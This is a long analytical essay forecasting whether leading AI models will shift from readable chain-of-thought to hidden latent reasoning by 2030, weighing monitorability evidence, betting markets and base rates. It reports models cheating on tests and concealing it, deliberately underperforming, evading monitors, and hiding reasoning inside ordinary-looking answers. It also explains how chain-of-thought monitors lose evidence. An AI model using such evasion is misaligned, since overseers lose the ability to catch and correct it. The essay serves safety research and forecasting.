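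Customers gain less from readable reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, note that people use written reasoning to judge how far to trust an answer, but they can only do this if the company shows it to them. Even Apollo couldn't see Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of an older model. Customers who never see the full reasoning have little incentive to pay more to keep it.

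OpenAI values monitoring enough that it now monitors all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

### What models can do without writing

Readable reasoning is less useful to a monitor if the model doesn't need it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning first. They fitted curves to the results and estimated that GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about three minutes.

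The horizon had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and that figure had doubled every 437 days.

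Three minutes may be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or to guess that a situation is a test, but Ward and colleagues doubt it is enough for complicated long-term plans. The estimate could be too low, because answering at once is unfamiliar to reasoning models and because a model might hide some reasoning inside an ordinary-looking answer. On the other hand, some benchmarks partly test memory, and for many questions the researchers had to use an AI model's estimate of how long a person would take.

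Horizons have grown faster with written reasoning than without it. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks, which gives growth of about 260 times over four years, compared with 15 times without writing. So models may have come to depend more on text for their hardest work even as they became able to do more without it. Their growing ability to work without text is a concern for monitoring, because a monitor could miss any plan short enough to fit within the no-CoT horizon.

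### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

Astra seems to be well ahead of the trend. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggested that its no-CoT horizon might be about ten times that of earlier models. At the old rate, a tenfold increase would take about 3.4 years (3.3 doublings). If GPT-5.5's three minutes is the right starting point, Astra's horizon is about half an hour, longer than Ward and colleagues projected for 2030. But that starting point is uncertain because the two groups may have used different tasks.

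OpenAI found that monitors reading only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors that also saw the model's actions generally did worse. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra. In two tests this was because Astra was more open in its final answers about what had influenced them, and in another because it hid its misconduct less skilfully than Sol.

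Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote nothing or almost nothing before acting, and its short chains tended to omit the evidence a monitor needed. The gap largely closed in several tests when OpenAI compared chains of similar, longer lengths, but it remained in two. In one of those two, adding a patient's opinion to a health question changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent explanation.

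When Astra reaches an answer in fewer tokens, its customers save money but the monitor has less evidence to examine. This can happen even if the reasoning stays in text and isn't replaced by hidden states.

Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, including in tests where it deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need such reasoning may still be hard to hide. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

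The number of flags also depends on how well the monitor works. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and its monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and its monitor caught 40. Flags would fall by half, although misbehaviour fell by only a fifth. OpenAI's other alignment tests support its view that Astra behaves better, but poorer monitoring makes it harder to know how much better.

Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests a wider decline. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might weaken. A follow-up in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported results from UK AISI's tests of models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

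### Did the architecture cause it?

OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that a change of architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought, which is one part of the problem. Controllability is how well a model can shape its reasoning text when asked to, for example by leaving out certain words. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its text might also be able to mislead a monitor. Korbak, Carroll and Baker had concluded before Astra that controllability was too low to be a major threat.

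OpenAI's statement doesn't cover Astra's improved ability to work without writing, which is closely connected to its shorter chains. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity, which means that the original model predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The authors, who included Pachocki, concluded that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

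Critics put more of the blame on the design. Constantin reported that safety researchers told the press much the same when Astra came out, saying that it was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that better prediction reliably lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, and that looped layers can add to the effect. A forum essay, *Astra is hard to monitor*, expresses alarm that OpenAI still relies mainly on reading the chain of thought while Pachocki admits that the company's ability to do so is "progressively diminishing". The essay also argues that some people read too much into the reports of recurrent depth.

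Both sides could be right. The design may not have made Astra better at controlling its text, as OpenAI says, but it may have helped Astra do more before writing anything. How much it helped is unknown. To measure this, researchers would need two models with the same perplexity and later training, one looped and one not.

The evidence on reinforcement learning has also become less reassuring. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that two large training runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability, which rose at first, but warned that much larger runs might turn out differently. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites several studies in which early gains levelled off or reversed as training continued. In Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models.

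These findings have two opposite effects on a forecast. If written reasoning becomes less informative in ordinary transformers, a company loses less by giving it up. But if those models can do more in each pass, the company has less need for a new way to carry out long reasoning in hidden states.

### Decoding hidden steps

Companies would give up less by switching to hidden reasoning if people could read the hidden states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them in Coconut and a related design called CODI, using small models with up to about a billion parameters that took six hidden steps before answering.

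The researchers first checked whether the models needed their hidden steps. On two logic tests, stopping the reasoning early, even before the first step, almost never changed the answer. They then trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning, or with hidden steps, so that all three methods had the same training. Coconut did exactly as well on the logic tests when it answered directly as when it used hidden steps. Its 97% on the search puzzles therefore probably came from the training and not from hidden reasoning. This result also casts doubt on the idea that Coconut searches several paths at once in its hidden steps.

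The models did use their hidden steps on arithmetic problems, though written reasoning still beat them by 3.5 to 29 percentage points. One problem was to find the total time spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers ran Coconut's hidden states through its output layer, the most likely tokens at successive steps included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and their sum.

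A search program looked for complete solutions of this kind among the ten most likely tokens at each step. Depending on the model, it found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the model got right, but less often for those it got wrong. A search for a known solution might match some of the numbers by coincidence, so the researchers developed a second method that proposes a step, changes the numbers in the question and checks whether the hidden state changes as expected. This method found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

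This is good news about current latent models, and failing to decode an answer could be a useful warning that it is wrong. But these models learned from written solutions, one step at a time, so their hidden steps unsurprisingly resemble human ones. A model that developed its hidden reasoning through reinforcement learning might not use steps anyone would recognise. Six steps of arithmetic is also much less reasoning than the thousands of tokens a leading model may write. The current models are easy to read partly because they do so little in their hidden states, and a company would have no reason to adopt a latent design until it did more.

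### Training for readable reasoning

Another approach is to keep the text and train the model to make it more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought if it helps predict the particular output that follows it. For each question, the model makes n attempts, each with a chain z and an output o. The reward for attempt i is

(1/length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ given zᵢ) − log(average of p(oᵢ given zₖ) over all n chains)].

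Suppose the model makes four attempts and one of them ends in the single token "yes". The probability of "yes" is 0.8 after that attempt's own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If "yes" were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help predict the answer.

A model could cheat by inventing a private code that links its reasoning chains to its answers. The researchers discourage this with a penalty that applies when a given chain leads to different outputs than it did in the original model. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains. They don't use a monitor in training, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one.

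The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its monitorability on a set of difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. This score combines the 0-to-4 scales for legibility and coverage from Emmons and colleagues. Their method then recovered 56% of the loss, raising the score to about 3.66, while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. If the shorter reasoning had cut 1,000 tokens to 500, for example, the final length would be about 600. On competition mathematics, the method recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving.

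The method also helped with a small model that earlier training had taught to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. The model cheated on 86% of the tasks at first, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cases. Afterwards it cheated on 27%, and the monitor caught 37%, with few false alarms. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85 tasks in 100 to about 17, mostly because the model cheated less, with better detection contributing a small part.

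The training can't guarantee that a chain reveals what a monitor is meant to detect. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) explains that the information a chain carries about the output is only an upper limit on what it carries about any one property of that output. Training might make a chain reveal more about which algorithm a program uses without revealing whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can ensure that a model won't manipulate its reasoning. Their method is still the most practical of these proposals for a company that already uses written reasoning, because it gives up only part of the saving and needs no new architecture.

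### Promises, disclosure and rules

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a joint statement signed by researchers from several companies and universities, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, and researchers at Anthropic and Thinking Machines. But they spoke for themselves, not their employers, and a company could follow the recommendation and still choose to reduce monitorability.

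OpenAI has made more specific promises. It says it will not train its leading models directly on the content of their chains of thought, since rewarding innocent-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide the rest. It also promises to report controllability when it releases new models. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some of its training, which shows that the first promise is hard to keep even for a company that means it. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer at Redwood Research wrote that OpenAI's investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

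After Astra, OpenAI added that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is. The promise also covers monitoring in general, and OpenAI lists reading a model's internal activity and training it to confess as possible alternatives to reading its text.

Other proposals would have companies publish more. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing and publishing standard evaluations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies give outside researchers access to the reasoning and disclose four measures: whether the reasoning is natural, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning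 helps them do so. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind currently discloses all four. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done.

Competition makes disclosure useful. Suppose hidden reasoning would cut two rivals' costs by 15%. If both keep their reasoning readable, neither has an advantage. If one switches secretly, it can charge less, and its customers may notice only the lower price. A company that can check what its rival is doing has less reason to switch first out of fear. But if the rival openly switches, the company also learns that it is at a disadvantage.

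Legal duties could in principle apply to every competitor. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. But signing is voluntary, and having to report that a model has become harder to read would not stop a company from releasing it. American credit law requires lenders to explain refusals but still lets them use models nobody can read.

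| Protection | What a company risks by ignoring it | How binding it is under competition |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement of 2025 | Criticism from researchers | Very weak |
| OpenAI's promise not to train on chains of thought | Its reputation, and monitors it can't trust | Moderate, but it doesn't forbid hidden reasoning |
| OpenAI's limit on further decline | Its reputation | Weak until it publishes the limit |
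| Voluntary publication of evaluations | Suspicion about what it left out | Weak alone, stronger if every rival takes part |
| EU code of practice | Questions from the AI Office | Moderate for reporting, weak for design |
| The company's own need to catch misbehaving agents | Security incidents and lost customers | Fairly strong while nothing else works as well |

The last protection is the only one that gives a company a direct reason to keep its models' reasoning readable even if its rivals don't. It becomes stronger as companies give agents more access to valuable systems. But it depends on the text being the best source of evidence. A company would lose this reason if it learned to monitor hidden states as well as it now monitors text, or if the text became too uninformative to be worth reading.

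## Putting a probability on each outcome

Looping offers modest savings, but companies still rely on readable text to catch misbehaving agents. That text is becoming less informative. To weigh these pressures, a forecaster first needs a list of outcomes that cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add to 100%.

### Four outcomes for January 1, 2030

The table sorts models by how many heavy operations (such as matrix multiplications) they do between readable tokens, and by whether reading the text helps a monitor.

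| Outcome | Heavy operations between readable tokens | Does reading the text help a monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Text at today's depth | Up to 1,000 | Yes |
| Bounded looping under informative text | 1,000 to 10,000 | Yes |
| Uninformative text | Up to 10,000 | Hardly |
| Long latent reasoning | More than 10,000 | Yes or no |

The outcome is whichever row accounts for the largest share of the computing power that leading models spend on reasoning.

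Ordinary models now do up to about 500 heavy operations per token. If depth keeps growing by 22% a year, they will do about 900 by 2030, so a limit of 1,000 leaves room for normal growth. At five operations per layer, a 50-layer model reaches 1,000 with four loops and 10,000 with 40. At today's depth, a model that loops twice may therefore still count as text. This seems reasonable, because total depth matters more for monitoring than whether it comes from loops or extra layers. In *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Arike guesses that a 32-layer model run twice is, if anything, slightly easier to monitor than a 64-layer model run once.

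Reading the reasoning counts as helpful if it raises the monitor's score by at least 0.1 on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.60 with actions alone to 0.75 with the reasoning would count, but a rise to only 0.64 would not. The threshold is arbitrary, but forecasters have to agree on one in advance.

The definition of long latent reasoning is broad enough to include a hybrid that writes ordinary text and also passes a hidden state from token to token, even if the hybrid does most of its long reasoning in the text. A referee would also have to estimate the shares of computing power, since companies don't publish them.

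### Scenarios and arguments

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, puts the switch to hidden reasoning in March 2027, when thousands of AI researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain discover how to give their models "neuralese recurrence and memory". The forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes the scenario's explanation, which compares current models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down. Such a person could do mathematics, but it would be much easier if they could remember their thoughts. The comparison is partly misleading, because a transformer's cache already stores earlier results.

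Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, at first took the reports about Astra as a sign that events were moving faster than in the scenario. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, he changed his mind after Pachocki's statement and called the increase in depth minor. A scenario describes one possible path in detail, so its date shouldn't be read as a probability.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that language models will still reason in text that year. It also predicts wide agreement that they have reached a plateau, which now looks unlikely. According to Raschka, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalization, while its predecessor scored 7.8%. The forecast about text may still come true, but a plateau no longer seems a good reason to expect it.

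Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six arguments for a switch and seven against. The analogy with human thought appears on both sides, but it is weak evidence for either. Einstein wrote that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking, and some people report having no inner voice, but most people find it useful to write their thoughts down. One study found no link between impaired inner speech and the ability to plan and control behaviour, but it included only 11 patients and measured inner speech only through silent rhyming.

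Besides the lack of hidden thoughts to learn from, a better argument for reasoning in text is that a useful model has to write essays, emails and code. If its hidden concepts are far from human language, it has to translate them, and if they are close, reasoning in hidden states saves less.

Training time is another obstacle. Companies rarely train a model for more than six months, because better chips and methods keep arriving. If a deeper model takes 10 seconds to process a batch of text instead of 5, it can process only about 1.6 million batches in six months instead of 3.2 million. The company can make each batch larger, but beyond a certain size, further increases help much less.

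Arike also points out that researchers have struggled with recurrent networks for 30 years. This resembles the arguments from fixed limits that did badly in past contests. The opposite argument, that hidden reasoning is strictly more powerful in the long run, has a similar weakness because it comes without a date or a cost.

One commenter on Arike's post suggested that readable reasoning could also help developers make models more capable. A model could find a mistake in its own text, insert a correction and continue from there. If the answer improved, developers could train the model on the result. Arike agreed that this belonged on the list, though he thought models might eventually learn to examine their hidden reasoning too. His final view was tentative, but slightly more optimistic about transformers than the betting market odds he looked at.

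### Prices on the betting markets

Betting markets provide probabilities, but few people trade in the relevant markets. Most of these use a play currency called mana (Ṁ). The table gives the prices of five markets on Manifold.

| Event | Price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| At least one leading model uses latent reasoning by January 2027 | 28% (October 2025, 3 traders) | 38% (December 2025, 7 traders) |
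| All leading models use it by January 2027 | 34% (October 2025, 1 trader) | |
| The best model uses it by January 2027 | 39% (April 2026, 16 traders) | |
| People can't follow a leading model's thinking by the end of 2030 | 86% (November 2025, 20 traders) | 70% (February 2026, 22 traders) |
| Early transformative AI reasons mainly in text | 56% (May 2025, 9 traders) | 47% (December 2025, 10 traders) |

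Two of these prices contradict each other. In October 2025, the price was 28% in *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* and 34% in *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*. If all leading models use latent reasoning, at least one does, so the first price shouldn't be lower than the second. Traders could have profited from the difference, but only one person had traded in the second market.

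Small bets can also move a price a long way. The market for Roger's question, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, fell nine points between May and December 2025 on only Ṁ25 of trading. Arike compared his own view with its price of 47%, which is little more than the opinion of ten people. In July 2025, the price of another market, *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?*, implied a 74% chance that at least one leading model would use latent reasoning by the end of 2026, after its only trader had bet Ṁ15.

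Manifold says on its page for *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason?* that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That average covers all its markets, so it gives little reason to trust the ones that hardly anyone uses.

The definitions cause more trouble. The 39% price comes from Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space*, which also gives 57% for January 2028 and 65% for January 2029. Its creator has said a model with a block that reuses the same weights would count. If Astra loops and is the best model, all of this market's dates should resolve to yes, even if Astra does nearly all its long reasoning in text. The market that one person had priced at 74% also counts models like Huginn, which The Information described as similar to Astra. The fall in the price for unreadable thinking by 2030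 is equally hard to interpret, because that Manifold market also counts text that turns into gibberish.

More people have taken part on Metaculus, where users submit forecasts instead of betting. In November 2025, 49 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) expected a public release around December 1, 2027. In August, 13 forecasters had estimated June 19, 2027, with a 25% chance of a release by September 18, 2026, and a 10% chance of one after 2029. Neither estimate covers how much the model would be used.

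All of these prices and forecasts predate the September 2026 reports about Astra. New ones could be much higher simply because more people now count looped models.

AI forecasters may be a useful alternative. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now match or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that prediction markets cover only a small sample of topics. He says researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters handle other kinds of questions, such as how one event would affect the chance of another. Researchers could ask several AI forecasters about the four outcomes every month, but would need to give them the same exact definitions that human forecasters need.

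### A starting probability from past contests

The rough starting probability for long latent reasoning is how often a new design in the earlier contests became the main one within about five years of its first working version or published proposal. I chose that window because Hao and colleagues published Coconut in December 2024, about five years before the date of the forecast.

Three of ten past challengers became the main design in their markets within five years, which gives a rough starting probability of 30%. The three were FORTRAN, Stockfish's neural network and binary HTTP, though binary HTTP is a borderline case because about half of home pages were still served over the text version in 2020, five years after HTTP/2 appeared. Mixtures of experts took about eight years and digital computers about thirty. RISC chips in PCs, Itanium, weight sparsity, state-space models and machine-learning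 credit models have not become the main design in their markets.

New evidence should change this figure according to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the outcome is coming than if it isn't. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a leading company would have built a looped model by now in 60% of the futures that lead to long latent reasoning, but in only 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 300 lead to long latent reasoning and 700 don't. The looped model appears in 180 of the 300 and in 210 of the 700. Once we know that it exists, the probability of long latent reasoning rises from 30% to 180/(180 + 210), or 46%.

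Working in odds gives the same result more quickly. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The evidence is twice as likely if long latent reasoning is coming as if it isn't, so the odds double to 6 to 7, which is again 46%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The Information's report about Astra led to news articles, forum posts and replies from OpenAI's staff. If a forecaster treats the report and two articles that repeat it as three separate pieces of evidence, and doubles the odds for each, the odds rise from 3:7 (30%) to 24:7 (77%), even though all three pieces come from one report. The two articles should hardly change the odds, since journalists would have written them whether or not long latent reasoning was coming.

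Two pieces of evidence can also partly overlap. Astra's greater ability to work without writing might double the odds if we didn't know that it loops. But looping may be one cause of that ability, so once we know about the looping, the ability might multiply the odds by only 1.2. That would raise the probability from 46% to 51%. A forecaster who ignored the overlap and doubled the odds would get 63%.

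A list of arguments can also count the same consideration twice. Arike's point that text discards information and his point that hidden reasoning is more powerful in the long run are nearly the same argument. The business and safety reasons for reading a model's reasoning are also nearly the same, because debugging a model and checking it for misconduct both require informative text. A forecaster would therefore learn very little from comparing six arguments with seven.

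### Updating all four outcomes

A full forecast applies the same method to all four outcomes. The past contests don't show how to divide the remaining 70%, so the example gives most of it to text at today's depth, because that is how most known models already work. It then updates on three pieces of evidence:

- A leading company has reportedly built a looped model.
- Tests that give rival designs equal computation favour about two loops, and none shows a gain from hundreds of hidden steps.
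- Monitors learn less from Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor's.

All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Text at today's depth | Bounded looping | Uninformative text | Long latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance of a looped leading model by now | 15% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Updated probability | 15% | 23% | 15% | 46% |
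| Chance of these test results | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Updated probability | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of weaker monitoring, given a looped model | 30% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Final probability | 11% | 22% | 33% | 33% |

Each update multiplies the probability in each column by the chance of seeing the evidence if that column's outcome is true, then divides by the total for all four columns. In the first update, the products are 40 × 0.15 = 6, 15 × 0.6 = 9, 15 × 0.4 = 6 and 30 × 0.6 = 18. They add up to 39, so the fourth column's new probability is 18/39, or 46%. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

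The test results bring the probability of long latent reasoning back down to 30%. It isn't lower because companies may have better unpublished results, and a gain could still appear in the next three years.

The probability of uninformative text rises the most, because we would expect monitoring to weaken on the way to that outcome. OpenAI expects monitorability to keep declining as models become more intelligent, though its researchers relied on two imperfect substitutes for it, no-CoT ability and controllability. According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. But OpenAI has promised to limit any further decline, and better training might reverse part of it. Someone who expected either to work would lower the 90% in the table.

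### Another choice of past cases

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability, and the ten contests are not the only reasonable basis for it. The five cases in which readability itself was at stake give a higher starting probability, 60%, because the less readable form is now the main one in three of them: binary HTTP, Stockfish's network and ordinary dense transformers.

New designs for neural networks suggest a lower probability. Mixtures of experts, weight sparsity and state-space models all failed to become the main design within five years. Three failures don't rule out success, so a common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a probability of 1/5, or 20%.

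The table keeps the same evidence and the same proportions among the other three outcomes, and changes only the starting figure.

| Past cases | Starting probability of long latent reasoning | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| New neural network designs | 20% | 23% |
| Ten contests between designs | 30% | 33% |
| Five cases about readability | 60% | 64% |

The choice of past cases affects these probabilities far more than the evidence does. The lower figures seem easier to defend, because famous successes are more likely to be in the sample of ten, and one of its three successes, binary HTTP, only just met the deadline. The 60% figure also doesn't account for timing, since dense transformers were already the main design before anyone tried to make them readable. A range of 20% to 35% for long latent reasoning would therefore reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure of 33%.

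### Scoring an expired forecast

Forecasters can measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

We can now score the market *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason?*, which had a deadline of January 2026. Its creator later opened another market on the same event, with dates from 2027 to 2029. People were still trading on all of those dates in April 2026, so the event had evidently not happened by January. The table scores the earlier market's price at four different times.

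| Date in 2025 | Price | Traders | Brier score | Score if the event had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 18% | 16 | 0.032 | 0.672 |
| April | 18% | 17 | 0.032 | 0.672 |
| October | 13% | 30 | 0.017 | 0.757 |
| Mid-December | 3% | 45 | 0.001 | 0.941 |

A single event is a weak test, even though the scores look excellent. A forecaster who gives an event an 18% chance scores 0.032 if it doesn't happen and 0.672 if it does. Over many such forecasts, if 18% of the events happen, the average score is about 0.148. The four scores also come from the same outcome, so they don't count as four successes.

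Most of the improvement came from the deadline getting closer. A chance of 18% over eleven months is about 1.8% a month, or only about 5% over the last three. The price in October was 13%, so either traders had become more hopeful or too few had updated their bets. One trader had bought Ṁ350 of "yes" after an interview with Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini 2.5. As the trader summarised it, Rae didn't want to make latent reasoning taboo and thought more capable models would probably make interpretation easier. Another trader had reproduced Coconut and found that it saved tokens but was "very compute inefficient".

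A broader market, *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?*, stood at 29% in July 2025. It also counted models that reasoned in nonsense tokens, but it would resolve to yes only if an opaque model beat every readable open model on two standard tests. If it resolved to no, the July price would score 0.084. This is worse than 0.032, but the two forecasts differed in their definitions and in how much time was left, so the comparison doesn't show which group of traders was better.

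With four outcomes, the Brier score sums the squared errors and runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The illustrative forecast of 11%, 22%, 33% and 33% will score 0.62 if long latent reasoning becomes the main medium and 1.06 if text at today's depth wins. A forecast of 25% for every outcome would score 0.75 in either case, so the illustrative forecast could easily do worse than this uninformed one.

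### Signs to watch

Forecasters can reduce hindsight bias by choosing thresholds before the evidence arrives. The thresholds in the table are judgements, set far enough from present results that ordinary progress wouldn't immediately cross them.

| Sign | Threshold | Outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Loop counts in leading models | A company confirms more than 4 full loops per token in a model with at least 50 layers | Bounded looping |
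| Loop counts in leading models | More than 40 full loops per token in ordinary use | Long latent reasoning |
| Gains from deeper loops at equal computation | Eight or more loops save at least 10% of total computation in a model with over 10 billion active parameters | Bounded looping |
| Gains from long hidden reasoning | At least 100 hidden steps beat written reasoning at equal total computation, after reinforcement learning | Long latent reasoning |
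| Hidden states passed from token to token | A leading company uses the design in its main model | Long latent reasoning |
| Benefit of reading the text | It adds less than 0.1 to the monitor's score in two successive leading models | Uninformative text |
| No-CoT time horizon | More than an hour before 2028, on tasks the model can't have memorised | Uninformative text |
| Training for informative reasoning | It recovers at least half of the lost monitorability in a leading model | Text at today's depth or bounded looping |
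| Published depth | Three leading companies let outsiders verify that their models stay below 1,000 heavy operations | Text at today's depth |

Larger looped models have used fewer loops, according to a research summary that Arike had an AI model write. Huginn used an average of 32 loops in training, Ouro used four, and Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, used two. If Astra uses three or four, as Arike guesses, it would already be a small exception to this pattern.

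One recent result, however, supports long latent reasoning. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct partial results and can even undo a finished solution. To counter this, the paper adds a running summary that learns what to keep from earlier loops and how much of each new update to accept. The resulting model solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. But it has only 7 million parameters, and Kimi K3 uses about 15,000 times as many for each token. Sudoku also suits this method because each correct deduction makes the next one easier. A similar gain in a large language model would be much stronger evidence.

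Hidden states passed between tokens could cross the limit sooner. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a design in which each token extends a hidden calculation that runs through the prompt and the response. With 30 layers in the recurrent part, the model would pass 10,000 heavy operations after 67 tokens. Zhang designed it with reinforcement learning in mind, but acknowledges that its gains in reasoning and its efficiency on real hardware have yet to be shown. Adoption by a leading company would be much stronger evidence than another paper like this one.

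The threshold for the no-CoT time horizon allows for Astra's possible half hour and is far above the older trend that Ward and colleagues measured. A training method from Anwar and colleagues points in the other direction. It recovered over half of the lost monitorability in one test, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. The next test is whether the method works on a leading model without making the model's answers worse.

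Outsiders can check few of these signs without help from the companies. If a company refuses to publish even the depth measure that Sheffield and colleagues propose, that is only weak evidence that its model uses hidden reasoning, because a company with an ordinary model may also want to keep its design secret.
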